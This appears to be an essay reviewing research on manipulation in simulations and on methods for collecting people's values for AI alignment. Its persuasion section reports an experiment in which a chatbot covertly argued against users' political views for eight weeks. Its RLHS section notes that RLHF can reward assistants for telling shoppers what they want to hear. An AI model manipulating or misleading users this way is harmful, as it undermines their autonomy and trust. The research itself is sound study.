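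In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a statement or action manipulative if it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective choice. This definition can cover pressure that everyone can see. Sunstein gives an example in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). He says that he worked on his latest book for 15 years, that he has two children and two dogs, and that he doesn't know how he will cope if people dislike the book. He then points out that he has just manipulated his listeners. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the body, by contrast, isn't obviously manipulative, even though it may work on people's feelings without telling them anything new. A lot depends on how much reflection is "sufficient", and the definition doesn't specify this.

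### One future, four simulations

Take the AI-run housing office that speeds up 9,900 applications and wrongly refuses 100, and suppose that those 100 applicants can appeal to a human officer. Designers could build at least four simulations of it:

- **Balanced:** The respondent lives through a quick approval and then a wrongful refusal with an appeal. She sees the figures, and a notice explains who paid for the simulation and how the designers chose the scenes.
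- **One-sided:** She lives through only the wrongful refusal and the appeal. Every detail is accurate, but nothing tells her about the other applicants.
- **Scored:** She gets the same scenes, figures and notice as in the balanced version, but frightening music plays whenever the AI clerk speaks. The notice doesn't mention it.
- **False:** Everything matches the balanced version, except that the clerk tells her no human can hear her appeal.

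| Version | Is the influence hidden? | Does it make her fall short of Noggle's ideals? | Does it fail to engage reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No | No | No, if she has time to think |
| One-sided | Yes, unless she could easily find out what is missing | Yes, because she gives rare cases too much attention | Yes, if the missing facts are crucial |
| Scored | Probably, because she hears the music but may not notice its effect | Yes, if it makes her more afraid than the office warrants | Probably, because the music gives her nothing to think about |
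| False | Yes, because she doesn't know the rule is invented | Yes, because she forms a false belief | Unclear |

The balanced version is not manipulative under any of the three accounts, and the false version is clearly manipulative under two of them. Sunstein's 2016 definition may not cover the false version, because the respondent might reflect long and carefully on a rule that doesn't exist. His more recent wording, in the Academy's interview, calls manipulation "a form of trickery", which covers the invented rule more easily. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, Sunstein also lists hiding crucial information as one way to manipulate. The one-sided version leaves out the 9,900 successful applicants, who are surely crucial to judging whether the office is a good idea.

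The accounts differ more sharply once the designers add a warning. Suppose the notice in the scored version now reads, "We added music to make the clerk seem frightening." The influence is no longer hidden, so Susser and colleagues' definition no longer applies. Little may have changed by Noggle's standard, because the respondent can know why she is afraid and still be more afraid than the office warrants. The result under Sunstein's definition is somewhere in between, since the warning encourages her to reflect but doesn't show how much to allow for the music.

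A warning would probably help more with the one-sided version. If she reads that the scene shows one of 100 wrongful refusals among 10,000 applications, she has the missing fact and can use it, but she can't correct for a mood in the same way.

Noggle's account has its own problem, because researchers can't say the music makes her too afraid unless they know how frightening an AI-run housing office really is, which is close to what the survey is trying to find out. A researcher who thinks such offices are sinister could say the music raises her fear to the right level. The hidden-influence account avoids this problem because researchers can check whether she noticed an influence without deciding what she ought to feel.

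The table also assumes that the designers want to lower her mark. But a composer might sincerely find AI clerks frightening and write music to match. According to the Stanford entry, some philosophers, including Noggle in 1996, judge influence by the influencer's own standards, so this composer manipulates nobody. Others ask whether the resulting belief or emotion is in fact faulty. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes manipulation as sometimes hidden but always careless. The Stanford entry reports Klenk's view that a manipulator disregards whether a method reveals reasons to the person it influences. A designer who adds music only because test audiences found the scene more gripping would be careless in this sense. This idea is useful for research teams, who may not want to deceive anyone but do want their simulation to have an effect.

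Using frightening music to play on an audience's emotions seems harmless in a drama, because the audience came for that. A respondent, however, is there to give her opinion, which other people will use to decide how to build an office.

### What VR adds

In *Real Virtuality*, Madary and Metzinger (2016) drew up a code of conduct for VR shortly before a new generation of consumer headsets went on sale. Their main worry about manipulation is that the designer controls everything the user sees, including how other people in the scene treat her, and can quickly change any of it to influence what she does. They think this is especially dangerous when commercial, political, religious or government interests run the virtual world.

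People react to a scene even when they know it is unreal. In one experiment that Madary and Metzinger describe, participants stood on a wooden ledge an inch and a half above the laboratory floor while the headset showed them a deep pit. They believed they were in no danger, but their heart rate and skin conductance rose anyway. This is another reason to doubt that a warning about the music would remove its effect.

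Some influence also continues after the headset comes off. People who had flown through a virtual city like Superman were more likely to help an experimenter pick up spilled pens than people who had crossed it in a helicopter. Madary and Metzinger also cite the aged avatars in the saving experiments, where the headset results were borderline. The evidence therefore supports short after-effects much better than lasting changes. Madary and Metzinger say nobody knows what long periods in VR do to people, and they call for studies of this.

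Their code includes several recommendations for researchers:

- Don't run an experiment that will foreseeably cause serious or lasting harm.
- Screen out people who are especially vulnerable, such as those prone to feeling detached from themselves or from reality.
- Tell participants that immersive VR can have lasting effects on behaviour and that some of the risks may still be unknown.

They also point to a conflict between benefiting people and respecting their autonomy. A simulation that makes someone save more or show less racial bias may violate her autonomy if she never sought that change. This concern applies strongly to value elicitation, because someone who agrees to report her views hasn't agreed to let the researchers change them.

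The code would do little to stop the one-sided or the scored version, though. Neither is likely to cause serious harm, and both could come with a proper consent form, since Madary and Metzinger don't ask researchers to reveal the effect they are studying. The recommendations mostly protect the participant, but value elicitation also needs to protect her answer. Madary and Metzinger would probably accept this criticism, because they insist that following a code doesn't replace ethical reasoning.

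### Can a headset show what someone else's life is like?

Even a well-meant simulation may misrepresent its subject. Ramirez, Elliott and Milam (2021) argue in *What it’s like to be a _____* that VR empathy exercises deceive and manipulate their users. One of their examples is *1000 Cut Journey*, in which the user takes the role of Michael Sterling, a Black man who encounters racism as a child, an adolescent and a young adult. In another, people got down on their hands and knees to control the body of a virtual cow raised for slaughter. The researchers who built it wrote that this would clearly help people understand how such a cow would feel.

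The argument starts from an imaginary food label that overstates the calories in unhealthy food and understates them in healthy food. Shoppers know that the label is there to influence them, but not that its numbers are false. Ramirez and colleagues think it manipulates them even if they eat better as a result, because a nudge that works by informing people has to be accurate. They then argue as follows:

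1. What an experience is like depends on the person's history, identity and unconscious biases, as well as on what she sees and hears.
2. A white user brings her own history to Michael Sterling's scenes, so her experience differs from his even if the headset shows her exactly what he would see.
3. The exercise presents itself as showing what it is like to be him, so she comes away with a false belief that she now knows.
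4. If she changes her views because of that belief, the simulation has manipulated her.

For the first step, Ramirez and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants watched a needle prick a hand. Their bodies responded as if sharing the pain when the hand was violet or belonged to someone of their own racial group, but not when it belonged to someone of another racial group. So even a basic reaction to another person's pain can depend on who is watching.

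The first two steps are convincing, but the third is weaker. Ramirez and colleagues show that designers make extravagant promises, but they have less evidence about what users believe. They quote the creator of *1000 Cut Journey*, who says that white users are often moved to tears and seem to connect more deeply with something they had understood only conceptually. They also mention an official at the US Holocaust Museum who found that some visitors to VR exhibits thought they knew how it felt to be in the Holocaust. We can't tell from either observation how common the mistake is. People can also learn something from a simulation without believing it has taught them everything. Someone might discover how hard it is to sleep on a night bus and still realise she doesn't know what it is like to be homeless.

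A disclaimer could prevent the false belief, but Ramirez and colleagues think it would also stop the exercise from working. An experimenter could test this by telling half the users of *1000 Cut Journey* that it can't show them what being Michael Sterling is like, and then checking whether their attitudes change less than the other users' do.

The criticism is weaker when the respondent takes part as herself. Ramirez and colleagues exempt simulations that offer a generic view, such as the view from a seat in an Olympic stadium, and simulations that people make of their own experiences for their own use. A homeowner who visits the AI-run housing office as herself learns how she would react to it. If the designer instead gives her the role of a woman who has depended on such offices all her life, she may mistake her own impatience for that woman's fear.

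Ramirez and colleagues recommend making the user an "engaged witness" instead, an idea they take from the Holocaust Museum. In one such work, visitors enter cabins that once housed interned Japanese Americans and listen to former internees tell their stories. The respondent could sit beside a housing applicant and hear what the refusal means to her. This would remove the false claim that the respondent shares the applicant's experience, but not the narrowness that Bloom objects to.

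### Text frames too

The best defence of immersive scenarios is that the alternatives aren't neutral either. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree to it when they hear the survival rate. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to put one first. The survey item "AI systems should run most public services" also has a slant, since it mentions neither shorter waits nor wrongful refusals.

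Text can also mislead by leaving out how something feels. A respondent may read that the office would wrongly refuse one applicant in a hundred, understand the sentence and feel nothing. By Noggle's standard, too little concern is as much a failing as too much. If a wrongful refusal is serious for the person refused, a text that makes it seem trivial has the same fault as the one-sided simulation, which leaves out something important even though all its details are true. People also accept appeals to feeling in ordinary moral argument. Few would call the Golden Rule manipulative, for example, though it involves imagining oneself on the receiving end of an action.

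This defence shows that an answer on paper isn't an unbiased baseline, but it doesn't justify every choice a designer might make. The Stanford entry answers a similar defence of nudges with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview, and the passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. He still does wrong if he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the car just before the door closes.

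The story counts against designers who aim at a particular answer, but less against those who are only trying to be balanced. The clerk has to have some voice, for example, and a designer who copies a typical real clerk's isn't pushing anyone. This defence works well for the refusal scene, which real applicants would go through, but not for the music, which they wouldn't hear. Ramirez and colleagues make the related point that a soundtrack makes a simulated point of view less faithful to a real one.

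### Large influences in plain sight

AI-generated characters can also make arguments, and AI systems are now very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that AI systems persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements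 did.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false.

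These conversations were openly about the policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared open and covert argument. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

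| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points | 1 (95% CI −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (95% CI 16.9 to 24.9) |

The hidden influence had about a tenth of the effect of the open one on the main scale, and its effect on support for the monthly income was indistinguishable from zero. A research team that screened its simulations only for hidden influences could approve the simulation that influenced people most.

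The experiment doesn't show that hiding an argument weakens it, because the covert group received far less of the argument. About 40% of that group never encountered the message. When the covert chatbot did bring up basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, and such effects fade. In the Hackenburg experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

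The covert influence was also partly noticeable. Compared with other users, those it targeted rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and as trying slightly harder to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade its users both strongly and secretly, because the chatbot has to wait for an opportunity and people may notice if it pushes.

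A simulation can raise its topic immediately, because the respondent has agreed to spend twenty minutes on AI-run services and can't easily change the subject. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues resembles her situation more closely. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert argument about basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a slanted character in a headset simulation could well have more influence than the eight-week result suggests.

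Whether an influence is wrong doesn't depend only on its size. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, separates what manipulation is from what is wrong with it and when it might be justified. Susser and colleagues object to hidden influence because they think it undermines people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a victim of manipulation can still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether a technology reduces autonomy. The covert chatbot's tiny effect fits this reply, since most of its users evidently kept thinking much as before. But they could still reasonably object to a company that tried the same thing on its customers without telling them, just as someone can object to a lie she didn't believe.

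If the open conversation's claims were true and relevant, a 21-point shift may simply be what happens when people learn about a policy they had hardly considered. If many of the claims were false, or came too fast for anyone to weigh, Noggle and Sunstein would both have grounds to call the conversation manipulative, even though nobody hid anything about its purpose.

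## How are people's values collected for AI, and what part do scenarios play?

Companies that build language models collect most human judgments through text, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid workers compare several answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, point out that a small group of employees instructs these workers. It is also hard to tell which values a particular comparison expresses.

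Developers also write documents about how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it to train them. Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, doubts that informed preferences have any special authority. Several Claude models are also listed as authors. The acknowledgements thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers but mention no public consultation. Willison (2026) counted fifteen external reviewers, including two Catholic clergymen.

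OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct its models (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The Spec includes short scenarios as examples, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases.

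### What the public has contributed

In June 2023, 1,000 Americans suggested and ranked what they wanted to ensure as companies made AI safe for the public. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's report *AI Risk Prioritization*, they wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about specific risks. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond to them, but had not committed to adopting them.

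That year, Anthropic experimented with principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the statements with the broadest support tend to be vague ones, such as "The AI should always do the right thing."

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more detailed exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests for which the best answer was debatable. They ranked four answers to each request and explained their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

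The 80% figure doesn't show that people endorse the Spec, since they reviewed answers and not the document. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data. So the model might have agreed with people fairly often even without the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having it rank the answers without seeing the document.

OpenAI adopted some changes based on the disagreements and deferred or rejected others. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. So the public has had some influence on the Spec, but OpenAI decided how much. It is unclear how much of that influence remains in the October 2026 revision.

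OpenAI also lists a more relevant limitation, that participants judged each answer in isolation, so they could approve of erotica, for example, without considering children's safety. It concludes that it needs methods that give participants more context and more time to deliberate.

### Forty million choices about crashes

Academic researchers have relied more on scenarios. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest such project. Visitors to the project's website saw pairs of simple drawings. In each drawing, a self-driving car was about to kill somebody, such as its passengers or the people on a crossing, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. A session had 13 pairs.

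The researchers used the recorded clicks to estimate how much each characteristic, such as being young or crossing legally, raised the chance that visitors would spare someone. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

One check compared people who had opened an optional written description of a crash with people who had seen only the drawings. Both groups' preferences went in the same direction, but they were stronger among those who had read the description. Those people chose to read it, so they may just have been paying more attention. Still, the result suggests that the crude drawings didn't exaggerate people's preferences.

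The website's limited choice of answers was a bigger problem. Visitors had to pick one group to die, and couldn't say that the car should ignore people's ages. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) let people say that the car should treat both sides equally, and people overwhelmingly wanted it to ignore age, sex and social status. Showing the original crashes in a headset wouldn't have revealed this, because visitors would still have had only two options.

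In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used the Moral Machine data to show how an AI system might use people's choices in moral dilemmas. They fitted a separate model to each of 1.3 million visitors, using about 14 choices per person, and combined the models to decide new dilemmas by simulated vote. If a visitor was distracted or misread a few drawings, those errors would have affected her model and its simulated vote.

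### Interviews, values cards and stories

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to know the reasons behind people's choices. They developed a method called Moral Graph Elicitation and tried it with 500 Americans, who were representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. It took about 15 minutes:

1. The participant picked one of three requests that someone might send to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl was considering an abortion. In another, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third asked what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol had used on 6 January 2021.
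2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked her what an AI system should consider when it replied. If she answered with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about times when she had lived by that value, or about someone she admired, and what they had paid attention to.
3. The chatbot turned her answers into a "values card", with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. She could edit the card until she was satisfied.
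4. She looked at other people's cards and selected those that would be wise to apply to the request.
5. She read three stories written by GPT-4, each about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser.

The researchers combined the votes into a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. Each link means that a majority thought one value was wiser than another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. They then ranked the values with PageRank, a method originally designed for web pages. If people think value B is wiser than value A, and value C is wiser than B, then C also gets some credit from the votes for B.

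Most of the checks asked participants what they thought of the process. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's position in the graph was fair. These results are encouraging if the aim is a process the public will accept. They are weaker evidence that the cards are accurate, because people might also be pleased with a card that describes them as more thoughtful than they are.

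Another check tested whether the cards apply beyond the request that produced them. Participants selected cards from other requests about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise, but the result would be the same if the cards were too general to fit one request better than another.

To check how the method treated people with relevant experience, the researchers found 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them, or about 13 conversations. As the researchers added more people's votes, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking, though it fell slightly in a simple count of votes. If the result held for other topics, the method could give weight to people with direct experience of a situation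 without anyone appointing them as experts. That would be very useful for questions about AI-run housing offices, but the evidence so far covers only one value on one topic.

The stories in the last step resemble one-sided simulations. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each story so that the change of values would seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. They wanted participants to judge whether the new value clarified or balanced the old one, not just vote for the one they liked. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people. A researcher could test this by showing half the participants a story in which someone moves from the new value to the old one. If most people in each group approved of the change they read about, the votes would mostly reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

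The researchers left training a model on the graph for later work, so their study can't show whether it would lead to better behaviour.

### Ten people play a game about online scams

De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play*, used a more involving scenario, a tabletop role-playing game about digital privacy. Ten people aged 21 to 66 played in two groups, whose sessions lasted about an hour and a half and two hours. Each player created a character, and a researcher narrated events and played the other characters.

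The game had eight dilemmas and ended with a personal data breach. In the first dilemma, players heard that they could enter a prize draw, apparently run by an official institution. They could decline, give a secondary email address or hand over their full details. They could discuss the choice with one another or ask ChatGPT for advice.

The players kept diaries of their decisions, feelings and disagreements. Afterwards they discussed the game as a group and compared it with their own lives. The researcher combined all this with field notes and gave it to GPT-4o, along with material on anthropology and instructions to write a profile of each player.

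A few days later, the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer for a discount at a bar. De Ninno and colleagues compared these answers with the model's predictions. They also tried leaving out the anthropological material, and replacing the full record with a list of yes-or-no choices they inferred from the game.

| Information about the player | Anthropological material | Correct predictions |
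|---|---|---|
| Full record | Yes | 80% |
| Full record | No | 70% |
| Yes-or-no choices | Yes | 63% |
| Yes-or-no choices | No | 41% |

The anthropological material improved the predictions for seven players and made them worse for none, so it may well have helped. The fuller record also led to better predictions. But this doesn't show that role-play works better than a survey, because the yes-or-no choices came from the same game and nobody answered a questionnaire without playing first.

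The most useful information may have come from players' accounts of their own experiences rather than from the game. In the group discussion, one player described being scammed online, and another said they regularly used the university's public Wi-Fi without worrying. An ordinary interview about people's habits might have produced the same stories and equally good predictions. A fair test would also need a simple baseline, such as the accuracy of always predicting each question's most common answer.

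The game also changed some players' views. The one who used the university Wi-Fi learned that it was riskier than they had thought. This is good for the player, but the later questionnaire then measured the views of someone who had just learned about online security.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) inferred people's values from ordinary conversation, without using a scenario. Twenty people texted a chatbot about their daily lives for a month, and a language model then predicted their answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values. The predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, though the model overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. An advantage of ordinary conversation is that people talk about situations they are really in, but this also makes it less useful for asking about a society that doesn't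 exist yet.

### Asking the same person again

All these methods would work better if people gave the same answer each time. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On average, people changed their answers to controversial cases around 10% to 18% of the time. They did so more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it.

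This limits how well a model fitted to one session can do. Suppose a respondent has a usual answer to each question, gives it 90% of the time, and otherwise slips at random. A model that always predicted her usual answers would match her answers in a new session 90% of the time. A model that copied her answers from one earlier session would match them only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Asking her each question three times and taking the majority answer would give her usual answer in 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of cases.

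Repetition helps less if she has changed her mind, because the majority answer might be one she has given up. Keswani and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of change in *Moral Change or Noise?*, which followed more than 400 people over three to five sessions of kidney decisions. People changed their answers to the same case around 6% to 20% of the time. For some people, the model that best described their decisions also changed between sessions, which suggests they were weighing the patients' characteristics differently. Models trained on earlier sessions became less accurate over time.

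McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI systems. On that view, a developer should expect to ask people about their values again after they have used the system for a while.

When people's answers are unstable, it is also harder to tell whether a simulation changed them. Participants in the trolley experiment by Niforatos and colleagues seem to have changed about 8% of their decisions between paper and VR, but people in the kidney studies often changed a similar share without VR. The better evidence that VR had an effect is that most of the changes went in the same direction. A respondent whose answer changes from 5 to 3 after a simulated day might have changed it a little anyway. To estimate how much, a researcher has to ask other people the same question twice without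 a simulation in between.

### Learning from outcomes that haven't happened

An AI system that learns by trial and error may have to crash a car before anyone can tell it that crashing is bad. To avoid this, machine-learning researchers have shown people hypothetical outcomes. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) propose a system that first learns from existing data how its environment responds to actions. It then generates imaginary sequences of behaviour, a user rates them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings.

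The system chooses sequences that should be informative: those it predicts the user will strongly like or dislike, those whose ratings it can't predict confidently, and those unlike anything the user has already rated. In a navigation task and a car-racing game, this method produced better predictions in new situations than earlier methods did. However, the users were computer programs, so the experiments didn't test how people react to imaginary outcomes.

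*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used human raters' feedback to train a system to collect objects in a 3D world seen from a first-person viewpoint. The system behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard trial and error. People had no trouble saying what they wanted in this case, since everyone agreed on which behaviour was unsafe.

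Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to value elicitation in *RLHS*. They argue that ordinary RLHF can reward an AI system for raising people's hopes. For example, a customer might rate a shopping assistant highly for saying that a television has the feature they want, and find out only after buying it that it doesn't. In their method, raters see a simulated outcome of the advice before they judge it. Assistants trained this way served users better than those trained with ordinary RLHF, both in automated experiments and when people evaluated them.

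This is good evidence that seeing consequences can improve people's judgments, but the case is favourable because a television either has the feature or doesn't, and the customer's goal stays the same throughout. A simulated refusal at an AI-run housing office may have neither advantage.

### Have researchers tried these methods in a headset?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of Moral Graph Elicitation, the role-playing game or learning from hypothetical outcomes with an immersive VR version of the same procedure. The Moral Machine comes closest, because VR experiments have used similar driving dilemmas and found that the headset made little clear difference. Klingefjord and colleagues compared Moral Graph Elicitation with online voting on statements, which is also text-based. Rahtz and colleagues used a first-person world to train an AI system and didn't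 test whether the viewpoint changed what people valued.

Immersive versions would also make it harder for the public to influence what the scenarios contain. In 21 of the 59 computing studies that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, participants only gave feedback or chose among options, and in 19 of those, experts alone had written the scenarios. Few members of the public could build a virtual housing office, but anyone playing a tabletop game can ask the clerk a question the designer didn't expect. De Ninno and colleagues suggest that a language model could run the game in place of a researcher. If that worked, the game would be cheap enough to try with hundreds of people, and others could answer questions about the same dilemmas without playing.

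## Can a future transformed by AI be simulated well enough to ask people about it?

Players of De Ninno and colleagues' game about online scams could check it against their own experience of the internet. Neither respondents nor designers can do this for a simulated city where AI systems run nearly every public service, so respondents might learn a lot about a place that will never exist.

Rahwan and colleagues think researchers can still learn something useful from simulating a possible future, a method they call science fiction science. Researchers recruit people today, place them in controlled simulations, vary one feature at a time, and measure what participants think and do. The method is meant to ease a problem that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to change while it is new, but that is also when people know least about its effects.

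In *How Science Fiction Can Save Us*, published in Nautilus, the same three researchers propose an experiment based on a Ted Chiang story about digital pets. A participant would spend an hour teaching words to an AI companion and solving puzzles with it, and would then hear that the researchers were about to delete it. She could allow the deletion and keep her $20 bonus, give up half the bonus to save the companion, or sell the companion for an extra $5 to a company with vague plans. The researchers could change the price, or have some companions say they were afraid of deletion.

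Because the choice would cost the participant real money, this design would avoid much of the hypothetical bias in surveys. But it would measure an attachment formed in one hour, whereas people may keep real AI companions for years.

### Three ways to get the future wrong

An ordinary experiment is useful if behaviour in the laboratory predicts behaviour outside it. In science fiction science, the outside world doesn't exist yet. What matters is prospective validity, meaning how well behaviour in the simulated future predicts behaviour in the real one. Rahwan and colleagues describe three threats to it:

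- **Participants may not react as future users would.** Someone meeting an AI housing clerk for the first time may be fascinated or suspicious, while a future applicant may have dealt with such clerks since childhood.
- **The technology may turn out differently.** About twenty years ago, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with using nanotechnology to enhance their mental abilities. Nanotechnology didn't develop in that direction, so the answers say little about how people would react to the kind that arrived.
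- **Society may have changed.** The COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots, which no simulation from 2015 would have shown.

Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic simulations mostly help with the first threat. A flawless VR simulation of brain-enhancing nanotechnology would still have shown people the wrong technology. It might even have done more harm than a survey question by making the mistaken forecast more convincing.

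Researchers could now check some older forecasts. About a decade ago, experiments found that people cooperated less with machines than with other people because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. Companies now use AI agents to deal with customers, so researchers could see whether customers exploit them. Counting how many such findings held up would give the best available evidence on prospective validity, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

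### Near technologies and moderate changes

Rahwan and colleagues advise researchers to choose topics that require less guesswork. The technology should have reached at least level 4 on NASA's nine-level readiness scale, meaning a small prototype exists. Its effects should show up within the length of an experiment. For example, researchers could study which embryos parents would choose, but not how stigma towards the rejected traits would grow over decades. The change should also be moderate, like that brought by credit cards or text messaging rather than electricity, because otherwise participants would have to imagine how the rest of life had changed too.

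Transformative AI fails the last of these tests by definition, since the term means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that researchers can still study AI by breaking it down into narrower applications, such as self-driving cars or AI systems that decide which patients doctors should see first.

Breaking the future into parts makes each answer more trustworthy, but it can hide what makes that future transformative. In three separate experiments, a respondent might accept an AI housing office, an AI passport office and an AI tutor. She might still reject a city that had all three, because she would have no human official left to complain to.

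So the advice doesn't rule out simulating a transformed society, but it does limit what researchers may conclude. If they want to predict that 60% of refused applicants would appeal, all three threats have to be small. To discover that a respondent wants somebody to be able to explain a refusal, they only need a scenario that is possible and clear enough for her to react to. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Feeling the Future* (2026) makes a similar case for using emotional reactions to scenarios as clues to people's values. Unease about a new way of testing drugs, for example, may point to a concern for safety, and people can then ask themselves whether that concern should guide development. But the unease could also come from how the scenario was written.

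Recent progress has brought some of these futures much closer. Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted, and that they increasingly act on their own. A research team in 2026 could build a working AI housing clerk from an existing language model, so the simulated technology for this office could be nearly the same as the real one.

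But fast progress makes simulations go out of date sooner, and it doesn't make the effects of AI smaller. It could also worsen the third threat. If society changes as much in the next five years as it used to in twenty, a simulation set five years ahead is as speculative as one set twenty years ahead used to be. Fast progress therefore strengthens the case for simulating an AI-run office, but not the case for trusting a simulation of the society around it.

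### Imagining a future can make it seem likelier

A simulation can also change how likely the respondent thinks a future is, even though being able to simulate a future is no evidence that it will happen. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

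Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a made-up disease. This made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver.

Detail causes a related error. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. This can't be right, because every future with both events includes a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman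 called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the story more believable even though the added event made it less probable. A twenty-minute simulation adds hundreds of such details.

Later research supports both findings under certain conditions. In a study of the 1984 presidential debates, Ariel Levi and John Pryor found that thinking about reasons a candidate would win changed people's forecasts, while merely imagining the win didn't. Karl Szpunar and Daniel Schacter reported in 2013 that repeatedly imagining emotional events made them seem more plausible, but repeatedly imagining neutral ones didn't. An immersive simulation usually gives people reasons to expect an event and also evokes emotion.

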